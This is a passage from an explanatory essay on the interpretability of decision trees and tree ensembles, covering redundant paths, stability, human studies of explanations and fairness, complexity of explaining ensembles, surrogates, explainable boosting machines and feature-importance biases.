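The 2020 paper measured how common this is in trees grown on 80 public data sets with two programs. Interpretable AI is a commercial product that searches for accurate shallow trees, limited here to six levels. ITI (Incremental Tree Induction) is an older tool that often grows deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% in the ITI trees. The table covers three data sets about credit or reoffending.

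| Data and program | Paths | Redundant paths | Possible cases they cover | Unneeded conditions in them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, Interpretable AI | 13 | 38% | 10% | 29% |
| German credit, ITI | 50 | 46% | 13% | 22% |
| Lending, Interpretable AI | 23 | 73% | 80% | 25% |
| Lending, ITI | 254 | 69% | 80% | 25% |
| Reoffending, Interpretable AI | 53 | 28% | 22% | 18% |
| Reoffending, ITI | 306 | 53% | 38% | 16% |

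The fourth column counts every possible combination of feature values once, including combinations that almost no one has, so 80% of possible cases may not be 80% of borrowers. Some of these trees were also inaccurate. The shallow one for German credit classified only 61% of test cases correctly, compared with 72% for the ITI tree, and a lender would probably not have used it.

Good trees can also have redundant paths. The 2022 paper examined 24 trees from textbooks and surveys and found at least one redundant path in each. The first tree in the 1984 book on CART has four paths, two of them redundant. Searching for the best sparse tree, as Rudin recommends, does not eliminate redundancy either. Three of the five paths were redundant in one such tree, built on data from Broward County, Florida, where courts used COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

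Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. That seems too strong for small trees. A redundant path still correctly lists the tests the tree applied, and cutting it from four conditions to three saves the reader little effort. The argument is much stronger for deep trees. On a thyroid data set, the sufficient reasons for a path of length 40 included only five or six features. Neither paper tested whether people understand the shorter reasons better.

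For a fairness audit, what readers infer from the extra conditions may matter more than how many there are. Suppose a tree splits on sex first and refuses a woman whose path is "female" and then "unpaid court judgment". If the tree also refuses every man with such a judgment, her sex made no difference and the decision passes the flip test, but anyone who read her path would probably suspect discrimination.

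A path can also leave out something important. High-income applicants from the north have the one-condition path "high income", which doesn't show that their northern postcode alone would also have secured the loan. The loan example includes 55 such people, 45 of them in group A. Izza and colleagues therefore distinguish sufficient reasons that use only conditions on the path from those that can use any of a person's features. An auditor looking for advantages attached to a postcode would want the second kind.

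Sufficient reasons can also help people contest decisions. Lipton argued that an explanation can do this only if it rests on falsifiable claims. "Everyone from the north gets the loan" is such a claim, since one refused northerner would disprove it.

### How easily a tree changes

The lender's tree begins with income because that split reduces impurity more than postcode does. Both features divide the 200 applicants into two piles of 100, and for equal piles the formula for the drop simplifies to

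$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 - p_2)^2,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the repayment rates in the two piles. The rates differ by 42 percentage points between income groups and by 33 between postcodes. If five of the high-income southerners who repaid had defaulted instead, the differences would be 37 and 38 points, and postcode would move to the top. Five records are 2.5% of the sample, about the share that Breiman removed when he got a quite different tree.

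Chance alone could produce this result. If the lender drew new samples with the same number of people in each row of the table and the same underlying repayment rates, postcode would win in about 7% of them and tie with income in another 5%.

A pruned tree that splits on postcode first makes the same decisions as the lender's tree, which splits on income first, but it gives readers a different impression. In the original tree, the lender seems to judge people by what they earn and to check the addresses of poorer applicants as a precaution. When postcode comes first, the lender seems to accept northerners automatically and require southerners to show they earn enough, which looks more like discrimination by neighbourhood. Both trees have the same gap in approval rates. They also have the same sufficient reasons, because these depend only on which applicants are approved, not on the order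 of the splits.

A measure of stability therefore has to specify what should stay the same. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) describes a family of measures that estimate how likely two trees are to put a random case into equivalent regions. The two loan trees score 27.5% if only identical leaves count as equivalent, because the only leaf they share is the one for the 55 refusals. They score 100% if the measure is agreement on decisions. The paper proposes choosing the most stable trees from a collection, a method that works with any tree-growing algorithm.

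*Boosted decision trees* (2022), written for physicists, notes that the different trees grown from slightly different samples perform equally well when the samples are large, but that their performance can vary a lot when the samples are small. Large samples therefore do not guarantee that two developers will get trees with the same layout, or trees that explain decisions in the same way.

A tree can also be stable but inaccurate. *Optimal Survival Trees* (2020), which is about trees that predict the time until an event such as death, points out that a tree with one split may choose the same split every time even though the data require three levels. In its simulations, where the true tree was known, optimised trees were generally a little more stable than greedy ones because they tended to be closer to the true tree. This small advantage supports Rudin's case for better search methods.

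An auditor's findings about a tree's layout may no longer hold after the developer retrains it, so the auditor would have to read the new tree. The auditor should not treat a change in the top split as evidence that the lender has changed its policy.

### Does seeing the model help people catch its mistakes?

The largest experiments on this question used linear regression, which adds up weighted features, rather than trees. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw its weights, and others only its predictions. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the models gave the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the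 presentation differed.

The first experiment tested simulatability directly by asking people to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed best, and those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model guessed worst. People who saw the two-feature model's weights were still no more inclined to follow its predictions, even though people would on average have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

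The researchers then included an apartment that the model would get wrong. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

| Experiment | People | Design | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
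| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

This is surprising, because anyone who can see the weight on bathrooms could work out that the model overprices this apartment. The researchers' explanation is that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The third and fourth experiments fit that explanation, because the effect went away when people had first looked at the apartments on their own or when they were told in a message what was odd. Another possible explanation for the first two experiments is that people who had correctly guessed the model's excessive price stayed close to their own guess.

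Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list decision trees among the models that future experiments should test. A path through a small tree contains fewer numbers than a formula with eight weights, so it might distract people less. But the effect still appeared in the fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model, so a small tree might not prevent it. The results suggest a simple precaution for a loan officer, who could read the application and form a view before looking at the path.

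### Do people notice unfair treatment?

Many researchers hope that explanations will make decisions fairer. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) systematically reviews the literature and sorts the typical claims about explanation and fairness into seven types. Experiments can test two of the more obvious claims. There is better evidence that explanations help people notice unfairness than that people who see explanations make fairer decisions.

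Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, studied how 160 people in the United States judged predictions of reoffending. The model was a logistic regression, trained on the COMPAS data, that used race as one of its inputs. Some participants saw predictions from the original model. Others saw predictions from a version trained on data that the researchers had processed to reduce racial bias. Each participant judged six predictions, rating on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the software had made them fairly, and saw one of four kinds of explanation:

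- the weight of each feature in the model, shown as plus and minus signs;
- the share of past defendants with each characteristic who had the predicted outcome;
- the share of past defendants with the same record who had the predicted outcome;
- the changes to this defendant's record that would reverse the prediction.

The last kind gives the reader the result of a flip test whenever race is among those changes. The researchers deliberately included cases in which changing only the defendant's race reversed the prediction. Participants rated these cases as less fair than the others, and they rated the original model as less fair than the processed one. The two kinds of explanation that covered the individual case showed the difference between cases more clearly than the two that covered the model in general.

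Participants' prior views also affected their fairness ratings. A third of them thought using race to predict crime was fair or were neutral about it, and this group did not rate the original model as less fair than the processed one. Telling people that race had reversed a prediction lowered their ratings only if they already objected to using race. This finding is less certain than the others because it was not statistically significant until the researchers added participants' prior opinions to the analysis.

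The explanation that worked best in this study would not help people notice unfairness in the lender's tree. The tree passes every flip test, so no such explanation would mention group, and any unfairness comes through a proxy for group.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested this kind of case directly. They took real loans from the American lending site Prosper and gave each borrower an invented gender, arranged so that men repaid more often than women. One version of their model, again a logistic regression, used gender. The other instead used the borrower's university, which was sometimes a women's college. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. The 350 participants saw the model's predictions before making their own, and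 some also saw a chart of how much each feature had counted for or against the applicant.

Participants who saw the chart were more likely to recognise unfairness than those who saw no chart, but only when the chart showed gender rather than university. With either version, those who saw the chart predicted repayment for fewer women, which made their decisions less equal. Some seem to have used the chart to justify the model's answer. One participant wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

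Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model favoured men. Some participants with the university version also learned which colleges were associated with women. The table shows what changed after participants had received all the information available for their version.

| | Gender in the model | University in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the chart | No significant change | More people saw unfairness, but decisions were no more equal |
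| With the chart | More women accepted, but no significant change in the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates | More people saw unfairness, and decisions became more equal |

The improvement in the bottom-right cell mostly made up for the harm the chart had done earlier. People who had both the chart and all the information did not make significantly more equal decisions than people who had neither. Participants also read in the same message that a lender should accept women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, so some may have been following that instruction rather than working out for themselves what was unfair.

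The results are harder to interpret because the researchers had built lower repayment by women into the data, so participants who agreed with the model also scored as more accurate. Postcode causes the same problem in the loan example. The researchers also counted a neutral answer as agreement with the model. Some participants acknowledged the bias after learning about the women's colleges but then chose the neutral answer, so the figures may understate how many wanted to resist the bias.

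Earlier experiments that Goyal and colleagues summarise also found that people can notice unfairness without correcting it. Schoeffer and colleagues found that people who saw protected features highlighted thought the model less fair and overrode it more often, including when this made the outcome less fair. Wang and colleagues found that explanations led people to make less fair decisions, and that this continued after the researchers removed both the model and the explanations.

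It is unclear how far these findings apply to trees, since Dodge et al. and Goyal et al. both used logistic regression. A tree might make a proxy easier to notice. The rule "Low income and south: refuse" gives postcode a decisive role, whereas a chart of weights shows postcode as one bar among several. But neither format shows that most southern applicants belong to group B, and Goyal et al.'s participants did not recognise the proxy until someone told them about a link of this kind.

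An auditor would also have advantages over these participants, who were members of the public and judged applicants one at a time. In Goyal's study, nobody asked them to look for unfairness until halfway through. An auditor knows what to look for and can examine all the decisions together.

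## What is lost when many trees are combined?

If a lender replaces one small tree with 500 trees, each applicant follows 500 paths, and the decision depends on the trees' total or vote, so no single path explains it. The lender still has every rule in the model file, but it no longer has a short list of rules that each decide a case on their own.

### How the boxes multiply

We can treat each applicant as a point in a space with one axis for each feature. A test such as "income above £30,000" cuts the space at right angles to the income axis. A tree consists of such cuts, so its leaves are boxes, which *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calls hyper-rectangles. Everyone in the same box gets the same output.

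In an ensemble, each applicant falls into one box of every tree. Two applicants are certain to get the same score only if they share a box in all the trees, so the ensemble's regions are the intersections of the trees' boxes. Three trees with 3, 4 and 2 leaves have nine leaves between them but allow up to 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 regions. For $k$ trees with $m_1, \dots, m_k$ leaves, the limit is

$$R \le m_1 \times m_2 \times \dots \times m_k,$$

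which comes to $10^{500}$ for 500 trees with 10 leaves each.

Most of these combinations are empty because their conditions contradict each other. The lender's boosted ensemble has two trees with two leaves each. One tree splits on income and the other on postcode, and the ensemble's four regions are the four rows of the loan table. If a third tree repeated the income split, there would be eight combinations, but four would require an applicant to have both a high and a low income.

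Counting the tests gives a tighter limit on how many of the $10^{500}$ combinations of leaves applicants can reach. A tree with 10 leaves has nine tests, so 500 such trees have 4,500. If these are split evenly among 20 numerical features, each feature has 225 cutoffs and therefore 226 intervals. The limit is therefore $226^{20}$, or about $10^{47}$. With 20 yes-or-no features, it drops to about a million, because only $2^{20}$ different applicants are possible.

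Even a million regions are too many to read. A patient auditor could compare the 734 paths in the bank tree that Izza and colleagues grew, but could not compare a million regions. The applicant loses too, because a full account of her refusal would be very long. If the trees are balanced, she goes through three or four tests in each, so the account would contain between 1,500 and 2,000 conditions, many of them repeated. Ensembles in public use can be even bigger. Police in Durham, England, used a random forest with 4.2 million decision points.

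### What a computer can find out

If a computer can answer questions about the regions, nobody has to read them all. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions. They use a standard called computational interpretability. A model meets it for a given type of explanation if a computer can always produce that explanation efficiently. The standard does not require that a person would understand the explanation.

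They considered five tasks. The examples below concern a refused applicant with a low income and a southern postcode.

| Task | Example | One tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | Does "low income" alone fix the refusal? (No) | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | What is the shortest list of her facts that fixes it? (Both) | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
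| Find the smallest change | How many facts must change for approval? (One) | Fast | NP-complete |
| Count completions | With "low income" fixed, what share of the possible postcodes leads to refusal? (Half) | Fast | #P-complete |
| Compute Shapley values | What share of the result does each feature get? | Fast | #P-hard |

"Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other labels describe kinds of difficulty:

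- A yes answer to an NP problem is quick to check once someone supplies the evidence. If a consultant says that three particular changes would reverse a refusal, the lender can try them and see. Finding them may take far longer. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of this kind. A fast method for one would give fast methods for all, and most computer scientists believe that there is none.
- With coNP problems, a no answer is quick to check. One applicant who shares the fixed facts but gets the opposite decision disproves a supposed sufficient reason. Confirming that no such applicant exists may require a huge search.
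- $\Sigma_2^P$ problems are harder again, because even checking a proposed answer can be a coNP-complete problem.
- #P problems ask for the number of solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.

Some tasks are fast for a single tree because a computer can go through its leaves one by one. To check a sufficient reason, it looks for a leaf with the opposite answer whose conditions are compatible with the fixed facts. To find the smallest change, it counts how many of the applicant's facts would have to change to reach each leaf with the opposite answer. For an ensemble, it has to look for a compatible set of leaves, one from each tree, whose combined vote gives the opposite answer, and the number of such sets multiplies as trees are added.

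Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for a single tree. The quick check by Izza and colleagues finds a reason from which no fact can be dropped, but a different set of facts might be smaller. The result on Shapley values concerns the final yes-or-no decision, and the popular program TreeSHAP avoids the difficulty by explaining the trees' total score instead.

Bassan and colleagues proved that all five tasks stay hard for ensembles even if no tree exceeds a fixed size. Their proofs for ensembles translate lists of rules into trees, and a simplified version shows why keeping the trees small does not help. Suppose that a lender has many grounds for approval, each a combination of three conditions. A tree with four leaves can represent each ground, voting yes only if all three conditions hold. The lender then adds trees that always vote yes, just enough that a single satisfied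 ground produces a majority. This forest approves everybody exactly when the grounds together cover every possible applicant, and checking whether they do is a standard coNP-complete problem.

For any fixed number of trees, every task except finding the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time. The algorithms need roughly $m^k$ steps for $k$ trees with $m$ leaves each, which is also the maximum number of regions. Two trees with 500 leaves each have 250,000 combinations, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. A hundred trees with 10 leaves each have the same total of 1,000 leaves but $10^{100}$ combinations. Limiting the number of models helps much less with linear models, since all these tasks are already hard for ensembles of a handful of them, and most are hard for just two.

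Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend fewer, deeper trees over many shallow ones. Such an ensemble is easier for a computer to analyze, but a reader would find a tree with 500 leaves hard to take in. Using fewer trees also works against the usual reason for building an ensemble, which is to average out the mistakes of many trees.

The hardness results rule out a method that is fast in the worst case (if the standard assumptions of complexity theory hold), but a typical lender's ensemble may be much easier to analyze. Researchers have translated tree ensembles into logical formulas and passed these to general-purpose solvers, which often solve problems that are hard in theory. Verifiers use boxes to prove that a property holds throughout a region. The results also reveal little about whether people can understand or use an explanation. A single tree with a million leaves counts as interpretable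 for four of the five tasks, and a sufficient reason with 15 features may be useless to an applicant even if a computer finds it quickly.

### Extracting a few rules

A developer who wants a readable model can keep only the ensemble's most useful rules. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) tests this approach by predicting household income from the 2022 General Social Survey, an American survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 columns. The paper measures accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in income that a model accounts for among people outside its training data.

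A tree with four leaves reached 0.28. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six levels deep, reached 0.55, but it had 32,000 leaves and therefore 32,000 rules. Ten rules extracted from the ensemble reached 0.50, about four-fifths of the way from the tree's score to the ensemble's. This comparison slightly disadvantages the tree, which had only four rules.

The method treats every node in the ensemble as a candidate rule, including nodes partway down a tree, which give shorter rules than the leaves below them. If $r_j(x)$ is the average outcome at node $j$, relative to the overall average, for a person who meets its conditions, and zero for anyone else, the method chooses weights $w_j$ to solve

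$$\min_{w}\ \tfrac12\sum_i\Big(y_i-\sum_j w_j r_j(x_i)\Big)^2+\tfrac{1}{2\gamma}\sum_j w_j^2,$$

with at most $K$ weights different from zero. The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second discourages extreme weights. The method never selects both a node and one of its descendants in the same tree. Earlier techniques such as RuleFit could select rules but not shorten them, so a deep ensemble left them with long ones.

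Choosing the best ten rules from thousands is also hard in the worst case, but how hard it is in practice depends a lot on the method. The exact algorithm picked 20 rules from 100 small trees with 1,000 training records in under two seconds, and took about an hour with 500 trees and 10,000 records. Two commercial solvers failed to finish even the smallest case in three hours.

Across 25 data sets, sets of ten rules had a median loss of around 10% of the ensemble's $R^2$. In a study of 21,023 admissions to intensive care, the loss was smaller:

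| Predicting | Single tree | Ten extracted rules | Boosted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Length of stay in intensive care | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The intensive-care rules fit on a scorecard. A doctor starts from the average stay and adds the contribution of each rule that applies. One rule adds 1.86 days for patients with more than 21 different kinds of diagnosis code, and another subtracts 0.85 days for patients with seven or fewer. A careful reader might ask whether those codes were available on the first day, since hospitals often complete them for billing after discharge. It would be hard to think of that question if the model were a combination of a thousand trees.

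These rules overlap, unlike the paths of one tree, so several can apply to the same patient. Ten rules allow at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations, but the reader only has to understand the ten rules and add the contributions of those that apply.

Liu and colleagues fitted the rules to the real outcomes, not to the ensemble's predictions, so the rules are a new model. A lender that wants to give the rules as its reasons should also use them to make its decisions. If it keeps using the ensemble but gives the rules as its reasons, the reasons in its letters will be wrong for some applicants.

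### Imitating the ensemble

To build a surrogate tree, the developer runs the ensemble on many cases and trains a small tree to reproduce its predictions. The ensemble still makes the decisions, and the tree is used to explain them. Surrogates are usually judged by their fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree and the ensemble give the same prediction. Liu and colleagues found that surrogate trees predicted the real outcomes worse than extracted rules did at every model size they tried, from 5 to 30 rules.

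A surrogate with high overall fidelity can still be less faithful for some people than for others. Suppose the lender wants a one-question surrogate for its boosted ensemble, which refuses only low-income southerners. The question can be about income or postcode.

| Surrogate | Fidelity, all | Fidelity, group A | Fidelity, group B | Gap in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if income is high | 77.5% | 70% | 85% | 0.20 |
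| Approve if postcode is north | 77.5% | 85% | 70% | 0.50 |

The ensemble's real gap is 0.35. The two surrogates are equally faithful overall, but one makes the lender look much fairer than it is and the other much less fair. A lender that wanted to look fair could present the first and truthfully say that no one-question tree imitates its model better. Researchers call this "fairwashing".

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proved a formula that covers this case. Let $S$ be the surrogate, $M$ the model it imitates, and $\bar r_A$ and $\bar r_B$ the averages of $S(x)-M(x)$ in the two groups. Then

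$$\text{gap}(S)-\text{gap}(M)=\bar r_A-\bar r_B.$$

The income surrogate wrongly refuses 30 of the 100 people in A and 15 of the 100 in B. The right-hand side is −0.30 + 0.15 = −0.15, and the gap falls from 0.35 to 0.20. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals within a group cancel, so a surrogate that made equal numbers of each in both groups would get the gap exactly right even if it misdescribed many individuals. An auditor who has the ensemble's decisions should therefore calculate the gap from them and use a surrogate only to look for causes.

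Balagopalan and colleagues also measured fidelity on four real data sets. They trained a neural network on half of each data set and trained two surrogates, a small tree and a generalized additive model, to imitate it on another part. They then compared each surrogate with the network on people who were in neither model's training data. The table gives the average difference in fidelity between groups, in percentage points.

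| Prediction | Groups compared | Tree surrogate | Additive surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Men and women | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Death in intensive care | Men and women | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 2.3 | 0.6 |

For the bar exam, the surrogate tree's fidelity in the worst-served racial group was 11.5 points below its average. The worst-served group was not always the smallest one. Giving each group equal weight when training the surrogate tree did not reliably narrow the differences, and in one case widened them considerably. Removing information about the group worked better. Keeping only ten intensive-care features that carried almost no information about sex reduced the differences to 0.6 points or less, although the surrogate trees could still rank patients less faithfully for one sex than for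 the other.

A later paper, *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), looked for causes in the data. It studied LIME, which makes up cases similar to one person's and fits a simple weighted formula to the model's predictions for them. In simulations, fidelity became more unequal between the two groups when the training data left out part of the disadvantaged group's range, when a feature predicted the outcome differently in each group, or when the model lacked a relevant feature. The last two effects also appeared in real income data. A better explanation method alone may therefore not fix the problem.

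A surrogate's average fidelity can also hide poor fidelity for the person who asked for an explanation. In an experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), a local surrogate agreed with its model less well near the person than across the wider neighbourhood. Most of the made-up cases lay farther out, where agreement was better, so they dominated the average.

Balagopalan et al. imitated neural networks and logistic regressions, not tree ensembles, so the size of the differences for a boosted credit model is unknown. The formula for the approval gap holds for any model.

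### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) avoids the need for a surrogate by restricting the ensemble from the start. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first software for it, building on earlier work on additive models. The model has the form

$$g(\text{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a starting value, each $f_j$ is the effect of one feature, and each $f_{ij}$ is the extra effect of two features together. The function $g$ sets the scale, which for yes-or-no outcomes is the log-odds, as in Friedman's version of boosting.

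The algorithm first sorts each numerical feature's values into bins, usually a few hundred at most. It then takes the first feature and grows a small tree on it alone to predict the current errors. It adds a small fraction of that tree's correction to the model, perhaps 1%, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature, it returns to the first. For the best results, Nori and colleagues recommend making 5,000 passes through the features, repeating the process on 100 random samples of the data and averaging the resulting models.

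The small steps stop the order of the features from affecting the result. The lender's boosted ensemble took one full step on income, moving scores up or down by 0.21, and then one on postcode, moving them by 0.144. If it had started with postcode, the steps would have been 0.165 for postcode and 0.194 for income. Southerners are slightly more likely to have low incomes, so the two features overlap, and whichever step comes first includes the overlap. With many tiny steps alternating between the features, both orders lead to about 0.195 for income and 0.145 for postcode.

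Thousands of trees may use the same feature, but they all cut the same axis, so the number of intervals grows by addition rather than multiplication. Five hundred trees with nine cuts each divide the axis into at most 4,501 intervals. The software sums the trees' outputs in each interval, stores the totals in a lookup table, and can then discard the trees. The whole model still has an enormous number of regions, but a reader needs only one curve per feature because the features' effects are added together.

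After fitting the single-feature effects, the algorithm looks for the pairs of features that would most reduce the remaining errors and trains a few pair terms in the same way. The loan data need one pair term, because without it high-income southerners score 0.74 although 90% of them repay. The table uses the plain repayment scale to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Applicant | Start | Income | Postcode | Pair | Total |
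|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, north | 0.69 | +0.195 | +0.145 | −0.131 | 0.90 |
| High, south | 0.69 | +0.195 | −0.145 | +0.160 | 0.90 |
| Low, north | 0.69 | −0.195 | +0.145 | +0.160 | 0.80 |
| Low, south | 0.69 | −0.195 | −0.145 | −0.131 | 0.22 |

The totals now match the real repayment rates. But someone who looked only at the postcode column would think the model penalises high-income southerners for their address, even though the pair term cancels the penalty. Pair terms make an EBM more accurate and somewhat harder to read.

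Each single-feature effect appears as a stepped curve, with the feature's values along the bottom and the contribution to the score up the side. A pair term appears as a heatmap, a grid coloured by contribution. For one person, the software can list the contributions in order of size, as in a row of the table. The listed contributions are exact because they are the numbers the model added.

The curves can reveal faults in the data. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained an EBM to predict deaths in intensive care and found a sharp drop in risk where a measure of blood oxygen was 332. Doctors had usually not ordered the test for healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. An older type of additive model, which fits smooth curves, spread the drop across nearby values and so underestimated the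 risk of other patients with those values.

Some questions are also easier to compute when a model adds up separate effects. If an EBM has no pair terms, a computer can check a sufficient reason by setting each feature outside the reason to its least favourable value and checking whether the decision changes. That takes one pass through the lookup tables. The shortcut fails with pair terms, because the least favourable value of one feature may depend on the value of another.

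Estimates of the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model vary. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, Krishnamoorthy (2026) tested a new interpretable model on 40 data sets, 16 of them artificial. Its average AUC was within 0.014 of that of tuned boosted ensembles. EBMs did slightly better than the new model, so they cannot have been far behind the ensembles. *TabArena* was less favourable to EBMs. On its Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, tuned EBMs scored 1236, against 1475 for CatBoost and 1150 for random forests. At those ratings, CatBoost would beat an EBM about four times in five, and an EBM would beat a random forest about three times in five. Elo ratings count wins and ignore margins, but the margins also differed. The best method's error was on average 15% below the EBM's and 8% below CatBoost's.

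EBMs are likely to do worst where three or more features matter only in combination. Krishnamoorthy points out that they can also miss an interaction between two features if neither is informative alone, because they search for pairs using what the single-feature effects leave unexplained. He also found that EBMs needed much larger lookup tables than his own model, so a readable EBM may still be large.

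The curves can also differ between equally good models. Chang and colleagues used the COMPAS reoffending data to train an ordinary EBM, which fits each feature in turn, and a version that always chose the feature that reduced the error most. Their losses, a measure of prediction error, were 0.586 and 0.589, but the ordinary EBM's curve for race showed a clear effect while the other model's was almost flat. The second model could have picked up much the same information from features correlated with race, so auditors cannot rule out proxies just because the curve for a protected attribute is flat.

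## What can importance scores and Shapley values show?

An ordinary forest or boosted ensemble has no curves to plot, so developers usually describe it with one number per feature. An importance score rates a feature across a whole data set, while a Shapley value credits a feature with part of one person's result. Both depend on choices that a bar chart of the numbers does not show.

### Impurity importance

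Mean decrease in impurity, also called Gini importance, adds up how much each feature's splits reduced impurity during training. It weights each split by the share of records that reach it, and a forest's score combines the totals from all its trees. In the lender's tree, the income split applies to all 200 applicants and reduces impurity by 0.088. The postcode split reduces it by about 0.17, but only for the 100 applicants with low incomes, so it contributes half that, or 0.084.

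These scores take almost no extra computation, because the training algorithm has already calculated the reductions. But they depend on the order of the splits. A pruned tree that splits on postcode first makes the same 200 decisions, yet its scores are 0.115 for income and 0.054 for postcode, which is about a third less than postcode scored when it was lower in the tree.

In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) call an importance measure inconsistent if a feature's score can fall when the model relies on that feature more. They give an example with two trees that predict disease risk. The first predicts 80 for people with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, so it relies on cough more. But cough's share of the total reduction in error falls from 67% to 44%, because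 the second tree splits on cough first.

Impurity importance also favours features with many possible values. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) grew forests on 120 records with five features, one numerical and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. The outcome was a coin toss unrelated to any feature, so all five should have scored about the same on average over 1,000 repetitions. The numerical feature and those with many categories scored much higher than the rest.

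The reason is that they get more chances to look useful. There is only one way to divide two categories into two piles, but there are seven ways to divide four categories, and for $k$ categories the number is

$$2^{k-1}-1,$$

which is more than half a million for 20. The algorithm keeps the best split it finds, and the best of very many useless splits will often look good by luck.

In a further test, Strobl and colleagues made the two-category feature the only useful one. The outcome occurred in 30% of one category and 70% of the other, but impurity importance still failed to pick out the feature despite this strong relationship. This is a problem for fairness audits because many protected attributes have only a few categories in a lender's records, while a column of postcodes may have thousands. A low impurity score for sex is therefore weak evidence that a model makes little use of it.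 Developers can now avoid this particular bias by using a corrected score from *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018), which takes almost no longer to compute.

### Permutation importance

Breiman proposed a different score, permutation importance, in his paper on random forests. To calculate it, the developer shuffles one column, so that each person gets somebody else's value, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become:

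$$VI_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $L$ is the error for one of the $N$ records, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is record $i$ with a shuffled value for feature $j$. Breiman tested each tree on the records left out of its training sample.

The lender's tree misclassifies 15.5% of applicants. Shuffling income raises this to about 32% on average and shuffling postcode raises it to 30%, so their importance scores are 16.8 and 14.5 percentage points. The order of the splits doesn't affect these scores, because they depend only on the tree's decisions.

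*Predictive Feature Generation and Selection Using Process Data* describes permutation importance as free from the bias towards features with many values, which is true of the average score but not of a single run. In the coin-toss experiment, useless features scored close to zero on average, but the 20-category feature's scores varied most from run to run, so it sometimes scored highest by chance. For runs with one useful feature, the table shows how often that feature scored highest.

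| Outcome rates in the feature's two categories | Ordinary forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

With the weakest relationship, the ordinary forest did no better than guessing among the five features, which would be right 20% of the time. The corrected forest chooses features with a statistical test that accounts for the number of categories and draws each tree's sample without replacement. Strobl and colleagues also advise repeating the calculation with several random shuffles before interpreting any score.

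### Shuffling correlated features

Shuffling one column can produce people who could not exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The training data contains no such men, so the model's predictions for them are little more than guesses, but they count towards the importance score.

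Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the problem with artificial data whose true rule they knew:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\text{noise}.$$

All ten features ranged from 0 to 1, so the size of a feature's coefficient shows how much the feature matters. With 2,000 records and independent features, forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked the features correctly. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, linear models still ranked the features correctly, but forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient. Forests and neural networks also often ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_9$, which has a larger coefficient.

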